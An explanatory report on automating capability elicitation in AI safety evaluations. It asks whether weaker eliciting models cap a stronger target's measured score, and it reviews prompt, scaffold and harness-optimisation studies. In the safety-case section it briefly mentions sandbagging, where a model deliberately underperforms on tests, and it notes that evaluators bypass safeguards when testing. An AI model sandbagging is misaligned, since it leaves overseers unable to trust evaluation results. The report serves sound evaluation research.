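# Limits on capability elicitation when weaker AI models do the eliciting

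## What capability elicitation is and why it is being automated

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. A model's test score depends on both its abilities and how much effort evaluators put into eliciting them. A model that fails a hacking exercise after reading a one-line question may pass it with clearer instructions, access to a command line and ten attempts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the gains from such techniques to those from five to twenty times more training compute. Two evaluators can therefore test the same model on the same tasks in good faith and report quite different scores.

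People used to do most of this work by hand, but AI models now do a growing share of it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, treats this practice as ordinary. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) allows evaluators to improve their prompts manually or have a language model do it. Here, the eliciting model is the one that writes the prompts, the surrounding code or the training data, and the target model is the one under test. If the eliciting model does its job badly, the target's score will be too low, and evaluators can't detect the error from the score alone.

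### What an evaluator can change

The prompt, meaning the text and other material the target model receives, is the easiest thing to change. An evaluator can reword the question, attach documents or code, or tell the model to break the problem into parts first.

A scaffold (or harness) is the code around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory, checks and repeated attempts. A chatbot answering a single question has almost no scaffold, while an agent that types commands into a terminal, reads the output and tries again has a lot. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists internet access, file management and repeated querying among the things a scaffold can add.

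Fine-tuning is additional training on a particular kind of task, for instance on question-and-answer pairs from the field under test. It changes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), while prompts and scaffolds do not. Evaluators can also improve performance by using more computation, either to generate many candidate answers and pick the best or to have several copies of the model criticise one another's answers. They may also need to bypass the developer's safeguards, since they cannot learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task.

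Elicitation is separate from writing the test tasks and grading the answers. In an example protocol by METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, evaluators elicit on development tasks, run the model on separate test tasks, score each run, and then aggregate the scores. NAAIMES gives a good reason for keeping elicitation and grading apart. Anyone comparing two models should grade both the same way, but may well have to prompt them differently, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it could do.

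AI models can do all of these jobs, but the final score doesn't show which job went wrong. A judge model that fails to recognise correct answers lowers the score, just as a clumsy prompt does. Evaluators can fix bad grading by rescoring the transcripts they already have, but to fix bad elicitation they have to run the target again. Many cyber evaluations avoid the grading problem by using capture-the-flag exercises, in which the target has to find a string hidden in a computer system and a program checks whether it found the right one.

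### Why a low score needs backing

Much of the interest in elicitation comes from developers using low scores to argue that a model is safe to deploy. In an inability argument, a developer claims the model is safe because tests show it cannot do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes such arguments as developers' main basis at the time for holding that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

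In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an example safety case for cyberattacks. It claims that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the evaluator uses proxy tasks, here two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, and sets a threshold based on how people at the apprentice's level score. If the model stays under the threshold, the claim holds, provided that several side-claims also hold. One of these is that the evaluators brought out the model's capabilities as fully as the threat requires. Goemans and colleagues note that this side-claim could fail either because the evaluators were not rigorous enough or because the model underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

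Let *s*(*M*, *e*) be the score of model *M* under elicitation effort *e*. The evaluator has tried one effort, *e*₀, and knows only *s*(*M*, *e*₀), but the inability argument depends on the maximum of *s*(*M*, *e*) over every effort *e* that a plausible attacker could make. If an attacker could also make effort *e*₀, the evaluator's score may be lower than that maximum but can't be higher, except through luck or grading errors.

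A successful attempt to elicit a capability is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. *Safety Cases* (2024), a survey of arguments a developer might use to show that an AI system is safe, notes that a developer can prove a capability exists by demonstrating it, but a failed attempt leaves open whether the model lacked the capability or merely did not reveal it. The survey also says that a red team (a group that plays the attacker) will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. Automated elicitation should therefore be compared with human work that already falls short of the maximum by an amount nobody knows exactly.

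AISI's first reason for doing elicitation research is to avoid underestimating what models can do, and it sees two other uses for the research. Evaluators can vary the elicitation to imitate attackers with different levels of technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing power. For example, giving the target model only the help a novice would think of shows roughly what a novice could get out of it. AISI also considers elicitation promising for forecasting, because what a model does today with a lot of help may hint at what later models will do with less.

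### The loop, by hand and by machine

Human evaluators elicit by trial and error, and the guidelines that METR (2024) published for the work set out the procedure in detail. The evaluators begin with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold available, run the model on development tasks, and read the transcripts to see what went wrong. They then sort the failures into three kinds:

- spurious failures, which have an easy fix that would work everywhere, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, or a model that submits an answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent;
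- real failures, which have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept;
- tradeoffs, where a fix for this task may do harm on others, as with a model that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

They fix what they can and run the model again. They may stop once no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. METR offered this as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation using the method.

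It is hard to sort real failures from spurious ones. METR's "real" category includes failures caused by an inadequate scaffold when a better one would be laborious to build or even to identify. A failure can therefore be classed as real because the person reviewing it did not see the remedy. METR thought a model could do some of the sorting. It counted bad habits, such as giving up early, as spurious failures if an attentive person with no expertise could spot them and GPT-4 could learn to spot them too.

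An automated version hands the reading, repairing and much of the sorting to the eliciting model. Designs vary, but the loop generally runs like this:

1. The eliciting model reads a description of the task, usually along with the target's current prompt or code.
2. It proposes a new prompt, a change to the scaffold, or a dataset for fine-tuning.
3. A program applies the change and runs the target on a set of tuning tasks.
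4. The eliciting model receives the score and, in the more informative set-ups, a record of what the target did when it failed.
5. It works out a likely cause and revises its proposal, or drops it and tries something else.
6. The loop stops when the scores level off or the allotted attempts run out, and the evaluator runs the best version on tasks that played no part in the tuning.

Elicitation depends on how capable the target is when the program runs it, and on how well the eliciting model reads the task, thinks of a change and diagnoses a failure.

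The fresh tasks at the end guard against the opposite error, overestimating the target's capability. An eliciting model that tunes a prompt and reports scores on the same questions can produce a prompt that works on those questions and little else. NAAIMES ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

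A current example is VeRO, a framework built by researchers at the AI company Scale. *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents* (Siegel, 2026) describes how an "optimizer" agent can edit any part of a target agent, but has a fixed number of attempts and never sees the final questions. The framework saves every edit as a separate version, so the researchers can trace a gain to the edit that produced it and undo edits that didn't help. In 105 runs, the largest gain was 19 points, on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that require heavy tool use. The optimizers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, while the targets ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which is older and much weaker than all three.

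### A small case from 2024

Using one agent to improve another first drew attention as a danger sign in itself. METR wrote a family of tasks called improve_agent as a proxy for an agent's ability to improve itself. In these tasks, an agent had to run a second, "reference" agent, understand why it was failing, build and test an improvement, and repeat if necessary. The reference agent's work was deliberately simple. In one task, it counted the files in a directory that were about machine learning.

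Auto-Enhance, proposed in 2024, was a larger benchmark with the same design. It would have replaced the toy tasks with established tests of software engineering, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and hazardous knowledge, and scored the improving agent by how much the reference agent's results changed. Capability elicitation uses the same loop, but to measure the ability of the target model rather than that of the agent doing the eliciting.

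The proposal included one worked demonstration, in which mt0-large, a language model with about one billion parameters, had to sort research abstracts by whether they were about the safety of transformative AI. An agent driven by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, could rewrite the prompt, test it, see the accuracy and try again. Two naive prompts written by a human had scored 0% and 24%, while two written by the agent scored 40% and 44%.

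This demonstration is now dated, and it is weak evidence even for what it covers. The researchers told the agent which function to modify and which script to run. The human prompts were first attempts, so the comparison is little evidence of how the agent would do against a person who is trying hard. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, and none of the four prompts reached that. A score of 0% is hard to explain unless the classifier was giving answers that the scoring script could not read. Much of the gain probably came from getting a small model to answer in a usable form, which fixes what METR calls a spurious failure. The eliciting model was also far stronger than its target, so the demonstration shows the loop working in the easy direction and on an easy kind of fault.

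### Why evaluators hand the work over

The most obvious reason to automate elicitation is the labour it takes by hand. METR hoped that a small team, already set up and practised, could finish its manual procedure within a month, and it still listed the labour as a weakness. The work also has to be repeated, because elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, as AISI found. Siegel likewise reports that when the Scale researchers moved their tuned agents to other models, the rewritten prompts sometimes did worse than the originals. Every new model therefore needs new work in every area of risk. At a month each, 105 rounds of elicitation would take a team almost nine years. The runs at Scale were smaller than the job METR had in mind, but the comparison gives an idea of how much more work automation makes practical.

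Release schedules add to the pressure to automate. In its first year, AISI sorted its testing into tiers to meet tight deadlines before model launches. The lightest tier was automated and took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, but it gave little confidence that the results showed the most the model could do. AISI tailored elicitation to the particular model, by hand, only in the next tier, and only if the first tier found something worrying. If weak elicitation in the first tier missed a worrying capability, the model might therefore never get the tailored testing that could reveal it. An automated loop could bring tailored elicitation into the first tier, where every model would get it.

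*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that developers cannot run dangerous-capability evaluations constantly during training. It describes the usual substitute, a safety buffer measured in computing power or months, which is meant to ensure that tests trigger a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Automation would allow more frequent tests by making elicitation cheaper, but it would also make the buffer depend on how well the eliciting model draws out capabilities.

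Research on the loop has mostly used strong models to elicit weaker ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), for example, examines whether strong models can discover reusable scaffolds for weaker ones, on tests that require tracking what other people believe. An evaluator with a new frontier model often has no stronger model to use. If the target is the most capable model in existence, the eliciting model must be either a weaker model or a copy of the target. A weaker model would have to read tasks that it may not be able to solve, explain failures that it may not understand, and recognise when a better scaffold was possible. Results from strong models eliciting weak ones cannot establish whether a weaker model can do this well enough, or whether its own limits would be recorded as the target's inability.

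## How the eliciting model's skill can limit the result

A target model may score lower than it could because the eliciting model never produces the prompt, scaffold or training data that would have worked. The eliciting model may also produce the right approach but then abandon it or select a worse one. More attempts fix only some of these failures, so the limit needs an exact definition.

### A definition of the ceiling

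The capability of a target model *M* at a budget *B* of money, time and computation is the highest average score *s*(*M*, *e*) that any elicitation procedure *e* within that budget achieves on fresh tasks. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) state the same goal for harnesses alone, which is to find the harness that gives a fixed model the highest expected score.

No eliciting model searches all of those procedures. It has some chance of proposing certain ones, which are the ones within its reach. In a given run it proposes a few of these, and at the end it submits one. The elicitation shortfall therefore splits into three parts:

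shortfall = (capability − best reachable) + (best reachable − best proposed) + (best proposed − submitted)

Suppose the target model could score 80%. The best procedure within the eliciting model's reach would give 65%, the best one it proposed gives 60%, and the one it submitted gives 52%, which is the only score the evaluator sees. Of the 28-point shortfall, the eliciting model could not recover 15 points however many more attempts it made. A longer search could recover 5, and better judgement about which procedure to submit could recover the other 8.

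The definition must also specify how many tries the target gets. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite the harness around GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on LawBench, where the model must name the criminal charges in a legal case. The new harness raised success on a single try by 25 points, but the gain was only 3 points when the model had 64 tries per case and needed to succeed once. On this test, an evaluator using a poor harness would greatly underestimate the model's reliability but only slightly underestimate how many cases it can get right at least once in 64 tries.

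A harder problem is deciding whose capability the score reflects. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, where strong models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini, one scaffold answered every test item with fixed code and rules and scored 88%. That score measures the builder's programming, since the target contributed almost nothing. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open question how to tell a capability that elicitation reveals from one that a heavily optimised procedure has added. In this report, a procedure counts as elicitation only if the target still does the part of the task that the evaluator wants to measure. A weaker eliciting model is less likely to cause this problem because it has less expertise of its own to build into the procedure.

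### Where skill enters

The eliciting model first has to propose something that works. Kim and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one passage. One question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness let the target, Qwen3-8B, search twice, but the second search only restated the question. In 128 runs, the target never saw the passage on the producer, George Litto. The rewritten harness used the second search to look up what the first had identified. The target then reached the passage in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. An evaluator with only the original harness could have tried 128 times and concluded that the target couldn't answer the question, when the cause was a badly chosen search query.

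An eliciting model learns more from a failed attempt if it can diagnose what went wrong. Suppose a target needs three separate repairs to its harness before it passes, and the eliciting model has a one-in-five chance of finding the next repair at each attempt. If it can tell from the transcripts that a repair has helped, it keeps that repair and works on the next, and needs an average of 15 attempts. If it sees only a pass or a fail, it has to get all three right in the same attempt, which takes an average of 125. With five repairs, the averages are 25 and 3,125. Capture-the-flag exercises usually end in a pass or a fail, so the eliciting model has to work out how far the target got from pages of terminal output.

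Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, describe harness search as "bottlenecked by diagnosis quality". When they switched to a cheaper eliciting model, they could run more rounds for the same money, but the harnesses were worse. Raw logs of the target's behaviour also gave better results than tidied summaries, which sometimes left out the detail that explained a failure. In the *AI4AI at Test-Time* experiments, the number of times a builder tested its scaffold barely predicted the final score (a correlation of 0.17). However, the instructions rewarded builders for testing sparingly, and they averaged about five tests each, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of running hundreds of tests.

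How much skill the proposing model needs depends partly on the loop's design. *Meta-Harness* (2026) leaves both diagnosis and editing to the proposing model, so that results can improve as models do. By the same reasoning, results should get worse when the proposer is weak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization*, instead keep past findings in an external graph that guides each new edit, and they report results that hold up across different proposers. A graph can spare the proposer from having to remember past findings, but the proposer still has to devise each repair.

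The eliciting model also has to choose among its proposals and decide when to stop. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared several search methods on simulated customer-service tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing changes and GPT-5.4 mini as the target. On the retail tasks, a simple method that kept whatever raised its development score found the best single harness, 23 points above the starting one. But on its least favourable batch of failures, the same method lost 13.5 points on average. Zhao and colleagues then estimated the results for a team that ran a method several times and picked one run by its development score. In the worst 5% of cases, the simple method ended 1.2 points below the starting harness, while their own method, PRISM, ended 10.1 points above it. Since Opus 4.7 did the proposing for both, the difference came from the search method. In a separate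 test, changing the proposer also affected both the quality of the repairs and the risk of choosing a bad one.

Some of the selection error is noise that no eliciting model could remove. Yang and colleagues validated most of their harnesses on 20 examples. A harness with a true success rate of 50% will score 40% or less on 20 examples about one time in four, so a good harness can easily lose to a mediocre one.

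An eliciting model that mistakes a spurious failure for a real one, in METR's terms, will stop too soon. This error is harder to detect because the model's log will look like that of a finished job.

### Hard ceilings and budget-limited ones

Suppose each proposal has the same chance *p* of working, and each attempt is independent of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one works is

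1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 20 attempts, this comes to 98.8% if *p* = 0.2 and 18.2% if *p* = 0.01. When *p* is small, a 95% chance of success takes roughly 3/*p* attempts, so the eliciting model would need about 300 attempts at *p* = 0.01. The ceiling is budget-limited in both cases. If *p* is zero, the formula gives zero for every *n*, and the ceiling is hard.

How much a budget-limited ceiling matters in practice depends on the price of an attempt. Yang and colleagues gave each search $20, and one of their best harnesses emerged after 23 rounds, so a round cost at most about 87 cents. At that rate, 300 attempts would cost at most about $260. If *p* were one in a million, the same 95% chance would need about three million attempts and could cost $2.6 million. Those were small models doing office tasks, and a single run of a long hacking exercise on a frontier model could cost far more. For the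 evaluation team, a budget-limited ceiling can therefore be effectively the same as a hard one.

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so they rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero. Hard ceilings are more likely to come from the rules of the loop. PRISM, for example, allows only three kinds of change to the code that sits between the target and its tools. A change can correct a malformed tool call, block a call with an error message, or block a call until the target has met some precondition. It cannot add code that retries a call or coordinates several of them, so for any problem that needs such code, *p* is zero whichever model proposes the changes. The restriction still helped overall, because it kept out many bad edits. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, the average gain on the retail tasks fell from 14.9 points to 4.7.

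The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which usually overstates the eliciting model's chance of success. Yang and colleagues found that a model with no record of its earlier attempts kept rediscovering similar fixes, and that several separate searches did better than one long one. A model may also have a blind spot that affects every attempt. For example, if the eliciting model has *p* = 0.2 on half of a set of tasks and *p* = 0 on the other half, its average is 0.1. With that average and 20 attempts, the formula predicts success on 88% of the tasks. The true figure is 49%, and no number of attempts will lift it above 50%.

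Even when the eliciting model can learn from its failures, its results are not always better than independent guesses would achieve. *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined ADAS, an earlier system in which GPT-4o designs an agent, sees its score and tries again. Thirty successive attempts did no better than thirty designs made independently at the start. GPT-4o gained nothing measurable from the feedback, and in such a case the simple formula describes the search quite well.

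An evaluator cannot determine from failed attempts which kind of limit stopped the search. If twenty independent attempts all fail, the usual 95% range for *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, runs from zero to about 14%. More failures narrow the range, but it always includes both zero and small values of *p* that an attacker with a larger budget or a better eliciting model could exploit.

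A plateau in the score also doesn't show whether the search has reached the proposer's limit or the target's. Kim and colleagues measured the share of hard HotpotQA questions that Qwen3-8B could answer at least once in 128 tries. The share was 70.7% with the original harness and 73.2% with an optimised one. When they ran the optimisation again with more hard questions, success on a single try rose slightly, but the share solved at least once stayed at 73.2%. The larger Qwen3-32B reached 78.0% with the original harness. The proposer was far stronger than the target, so the plateau probably reflects the target's own limits. With a weak proposer, the same plateau would be much harder to interpret. The gap between the two Qwen models is also small. The percentages look like counts out of 41 questions, which would put the models two questions apart.

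### Imperfect judges and verifiable scores

The formula counts a search as successful once it produces a working procedure, but a judge still has to recognise that procedure. Suppose an eliciting model produces 200 candidates, of which 2 work, and a judge model accepts 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. On average it accepts 1.6 good candidates and 9.9 bad ones. Only about 14% of the accepted candidates work, so an evaluator who picks one at random will usually pick one that fails, and the target's score will be low even though the search found working procedures.

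Doubling the number of candidates to 400 doubles both numbers, so the share of accepted candidates that work stays at 14%. The judge's false acceptance rate matters more. If the judge wrongly accepted 0.5% of the bad candidates instead of 5%, about 62% of the accepted ones would work. False rejections do less harm because a longer search makes up for them. Missing a fifth of the good candidates only lowers the effective *p* from 0.01 to 0.008.

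In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe a general limit on models that keep generating answers until one passes a check. If the check sometimes passes wrong answers, resampling cannot lower that error rate, so accuracy has an upper bound whatever the computing budget. On two coding benchmarks with incomplete tests, they found that weaker models produced more wrong answers that passed. Once they counted the harm done by accepting wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

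If a second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 72% of the candidates that both accepted would work. Two language models may well share their mistakes, though. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding model judges with the same blind spots can make wrong answers more likely to be accepted. It also notes that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often than those from weaker ones. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues if stronger models make fewer but less obvious mistakes, which are the ones a weak judge of a strong target has to catch.

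Scoring candidates with a program or against a known answer removes most of this problem. If the program accepts only candidates that work, one acceptance is enough, and the eliciting model doesn't need to judge the subject itself. But the scoring has to be accurate. Kim and colleagues found that HotpotQA's exact-match scoring gave no credit for the answer "Marcy Playground was formed first" because the expected answer was "Marcy Playground". Under that rule Qwen3-32B scored below the smaller Qwen3-8B, and a more lenient scorer reversed the order. A search guided by such a score will favour harnesses that make the target's answers terse.

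A weak model used as a judge can lower the final score by picking the wrong elicitation procedure during tuning, or raise it by passing incorrect answers in the final test. An evaluation that uses the same weak model for both jobs can contain both errors.

### Can a model elicit what it cannot do?

A weaker model may be able to elicit capabilities it lacks, although a model that cannot break into a server looks badly placed to coach one that can. If eliciting models could never do this, the measured capability of any target would be capped at the eliciting model's own level. A low score for a stronger target would then be very little evidence of what the target cannot do.

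The rule assumes that eliciting a performance takes the same skill as giving it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) defines writing useful changes to a harness and benefiting from them as separate abilities, and its definitions don't require one model to have both. Recognising success can also be much easier than achieving it, just as a person who can't open a safe can still see that it is open.

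Nie and colleagues give the clearest counterexample. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to design workflows for stronger models. In each round, it wrote a workflow as a Python function, saw the accuracy on validation questions and some of the errors, and revised its design. On GSM Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, GPT-4o-mini scored 39.5% when told to reason step by step and 76.6% inside the trained model's workflow. The workflow has GPT-4o-mini write five programs for each problem, runs them, and takes the most common result. The small model can learn from the validation score that GPT-4o-mini does better when it writes code, without having to solve the problems itself.

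In this example the target supplies most of the skill. The same is true of the workflow that the small model designed for MMLU Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. In that workflow, the stronger model answers as several experts, revises each answer and votes. An eliciting model can ask for these steps without knowing any of the subjects.

A model can even elicit better performance from a copy of itself than it achieves by answering directly. When GPT-5.4 mini built scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini in the *AI4AI at Test-Time* experiments, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points. Part of that gain is not strictly elicitation, because code in the scaffolds answered between 31% and 75% of the items. The rest is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model cannot elicit performance above its own unaided level.

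Nie and colleagues got these results under conditions that a dangerous-capability evaluation may not meet. They had questions with known answers, which they used to train the small model and guide its search. Their target models were not the frontier models of the time, and they acknowledge that a wider gap between the small model and its target could cause new difficulties and that long tasks may need other methods. The useful changes were also generic, such as writing code, sampling several answers and voting, which a small model can learn once and apply almost anywhere.

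The rule is more accurate when finding the useful change requires knowing the subject. Yang and colleagues report that 81% of their successful harnesses addressed gaps in the target's knowledge, for example by explaining how a company's database names its tables. An eliciting model can find that kind of fact in the transcripts, but it is harder to tell from them that a chemist would have chosen a different reagent at step four. Unless the target suggests that change, the eliciting model may have almost no chance of proposing it.

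*Harness-Zero* (2026) tested something close to this on a chemistry benchmark about identifying the starting materials that produce a given compound. An agent reviews each step the target proposes and can replace it before it takes effect. With a strong model in both roles, this setup scored slightly higher than an optimised code harness, by 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it scored 12 points lower. As reviewer, Qwen replaced 66% of the steps it looked at, and its changes did more harm than good. The same model always played both roles, so the experiment did not test a weak reviewer with a strong target. But a strong target would have proposed more correct steps for that reviewer to wrongly replace.

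The rule also applies more strongly when no program can check the result. A program can confirm that the target found a hidden string, but it cannot quickly confirm that a written plan for a laboratory procedure would work, so the eliciting model has to judge the plan using its own knowledge of the subject. If it cannot tell a sound plan from one that only seems plausible, it may discard the prompt that produced the sound plan, and the evaluator will never see what the target could do.

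## Prompts written by models

An eliciting model can try hundreds of prompts with fairly little compute, which researchers call automatic prompt optimisation. In a few experiments, researchers keep the target model fixed and change only the model that writes the prompts. This is the most direct way to see whether the prompt-writing model's skill limits the target's score.

### Searching by score

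*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, a simple version of the loop described earlier. In each round, the eliciting model receives a few sample questions and a list of earlier instructions with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best. It writes up to eight new instructions, a program scores them on a small set of training questions, and the best ones go into the next request. The request never shows how the target worked through a question, so the eliciting model has to guess from the scores what makes one instruction better than another.

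The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the target model. PaLM 2-L solved 34.0% of the problems with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", a prompt from earlier work. All four eliciting models found better prompts. PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% with the prompt from a version of itself trained to follow instructions, 79.9% with its own prompt, 78.5% with GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 74.5% with GPT-4's.

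GPT-4 was probably the most capable of the four models, but it came last at finding words that suit PaLM 2-L. This seems to be a different skill from searching in general, which GPT-4 did well. When the same researchers had models plan a route through 50 points by trial and error, GPT-4's routes were 11% longer than the best possible, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's were 133% longer. The test of the prompts has 1,319 questions, so sampling noise could easily explain the gaps between the top three models but probably not the gap between them and GPT-4. The search also involves luck, and another GPT-4 search might have found a better sentence.

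*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) reported that OPRO does little for small models, and concluded that they cannot optimise their own prompts. LLaMA-2-13b scored 31.2% on GSM8K with the prompt it found for itself and 32.8% with "Let's think step by step". For LLaMA-2-70b the figures were 28.0% and 39.4%. Google's larger Gemini-Pro improved from 71.3% to 76.9%.

Their main experiment can't quite support that, because the same model wrote the prompts and answered the questions. A low score could mean that LLaMA-2-13b writes poor prompts or that it can't make use of good ones. Size doesn't explain the pattern well either, since the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7b, gained more than five points and the 70-billion-parameter model lost the most. They also had LLaMA-2-13b write prompts for Gemini-Pro. They reported that changing the target raised accuracy by 5%, and suspected that the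 small model was not making full use of Gemini-Pro. An evaluator with a new frontier model would face this kind of pairing, but one pair of 2023 models on one maths test is very little evidence.

They also found that final accuracy depended on how they asked LLaMA-2-13b for a better instruction, a result that matters more for evaluators. Across four wordings of this standing request, accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 31.2%. A person wrote all four, so an eliciting model can look unskilled when a person has briefed it badly.

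### Reading the failures

Newer methods, called reflective optimisers, let the eliciting model read what the target did. The best known is GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which keeps a pool of prompts. In each round, it picks one and runs the target on a few questions. The eliciting model then receives the prompt, a record of the target's steps, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler error. The model uses these to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same questions, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

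GEPA chooses which prompt to build on at random from those that do best on at least one validation question, favouring those that lead on many. A prompt that solves one hard question can therefore be kept and improved even if its average score is low. With Qwen3-8B, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points on four tasks, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always built on the prompt with the highest average.

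Reflection helps most when the starting prompt is bad. In *ESPO* (2026), every method began from a deliberately weak prompt; the one for classifying tweets told the target to lean towards "negative". Accuracy started at 31.1% on average. Adding worked examples to the bad instruction lowered it to 29.7%, a search guided only by scores raised it to 50.9%, and the paper's own reflective method raised it to 74.7%. Reflection can also overfit. In a run that *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) traces step by step, an early reflective method first added useful general guidance, then added rules that fitted particular examples. These rules failed to generalise and sometimes lowered the score.

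Small models do much better with these methods than the 2024 results suggest. Qwen3-8B raised its own average over six tasks by 9.6 points with GEPA. In *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own prompts under nine strategies. The best strategy showed the model only failures and gained 8.0 points on average over five datasets. A strategy that showed it no examples improved on its starting prompt fastest, so an evaluator watching the tuning scores would have picked it, but its final gain was only 1.4 points.

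Agrawal and colleagues also tried something close to weak-to-strong elicitation. They took the prompts that Qwen3-8B had written for itself and gave them, unchanged, to the stronger GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain it got from prompts it wrote itself.

The average combines very different results from different tasks. On the two tasks that involve looking up facts in several steps, the weaker model's prompts raised scores by a total of 36.0 points, compared with 36.3 for the stronger model's own prompts. On the two maths tasks, the weaker model's prompts added only 4.5 points in total, little more than a quarter of the 15.9 points added by the stronger model's. This fits the earlier distinction between generic changes, which a weak model can often find, and changes that require knowing the subject. The maths figures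 are noisy, since one of the two tests has only 30 problems. Some of the shortfall may also be because Qwen3-8B was correcting its own mistakes and never saw GPT-4.1 Mini's.

A model that writes prompts can have the same limitation. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) took a model that had learned to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and used it to write prompts for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro's success rate on a bracket-matching task rose from 72.5% to 80%, but Flash reached 91% with the same prompt writer. An evaluator who relied on this prompt writer would have ranked Pro below Flash on this task.

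### Changing the writer and keeping the target

In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, the clearest recent comparison, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) had four models write prompts for the same target, GPT-4.1, using each of four methods. The methods were GEPA; MIPRO, which searches over combinations of instructions and examples; ACE, which collects lessons from individual examples in a playbook; and their own method, RPT. In RPT, the eliciting model calls a function that runs the target on the whole tuning set and returns a report grouping its failures into recurring types. The eliciting model then rewrites the prompt using that report and all the earlier ones.

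The table gives GPT-4.1's average final score on three tests: multi-step questions, maths, and specialist numerical problems (Formula). The methods did not all start from the same prompts, so scores can be fairly compared only within a column.

| Eliciting model | ACE | GEPA | MIPRO | RPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.6 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 70.1 |
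| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 61.9 | 60.0 | 67.7 |

The choice of eliciting model changed the result by 1.6 points with GEPA and by 6.6 points with RPT, where the larger model of each family did better. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say this is because RPT relies on the eliciting model to connect old edits with new failures and decide what to change next.

Most of RPT's spread comes from Formula, where GPT-5 raised GPT-4.1 from 72.3% to 84.0% and the other three eliciting models got it no higher than 74.0%. With ACE, the same three models brought GPT-4.1 to between 83.0% and 85.0%. So 74% was not the limit of GPT-4.1 or of what these models could elicit, though someone looking only at their RPT runs might have concluded that it was. The shortfall came from pairing a less capable model with a demanding search method.

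These results provide little evidence about how well weak models can elicit strong models' capabilities, because all four eliciting models are newer than GPT-4.1, and even the two small ones may match it at this kind of work.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, covered a wider range of ability by running the same search with 15 models, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on eight tasks. Two of the tasks were to write prompts for GPT-4o mini, one for summarising dialogues and one for simplifying text. The other six included route planning and finding equations. Each search ran for 30 rounds of ten proposals.

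Models that were better at a task on the first try usually got better final results, but models with nearly the same starting ability often got very different ones. The rate at which a model's proposals improved on the ones it was revising was a better predictor. Adding that rate to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained from 20% to 37%, and first-try ability no longer had a clear effect of its own. Good optimisers made many small improvements near their best solution, while poor ones kept switching to new ideas.

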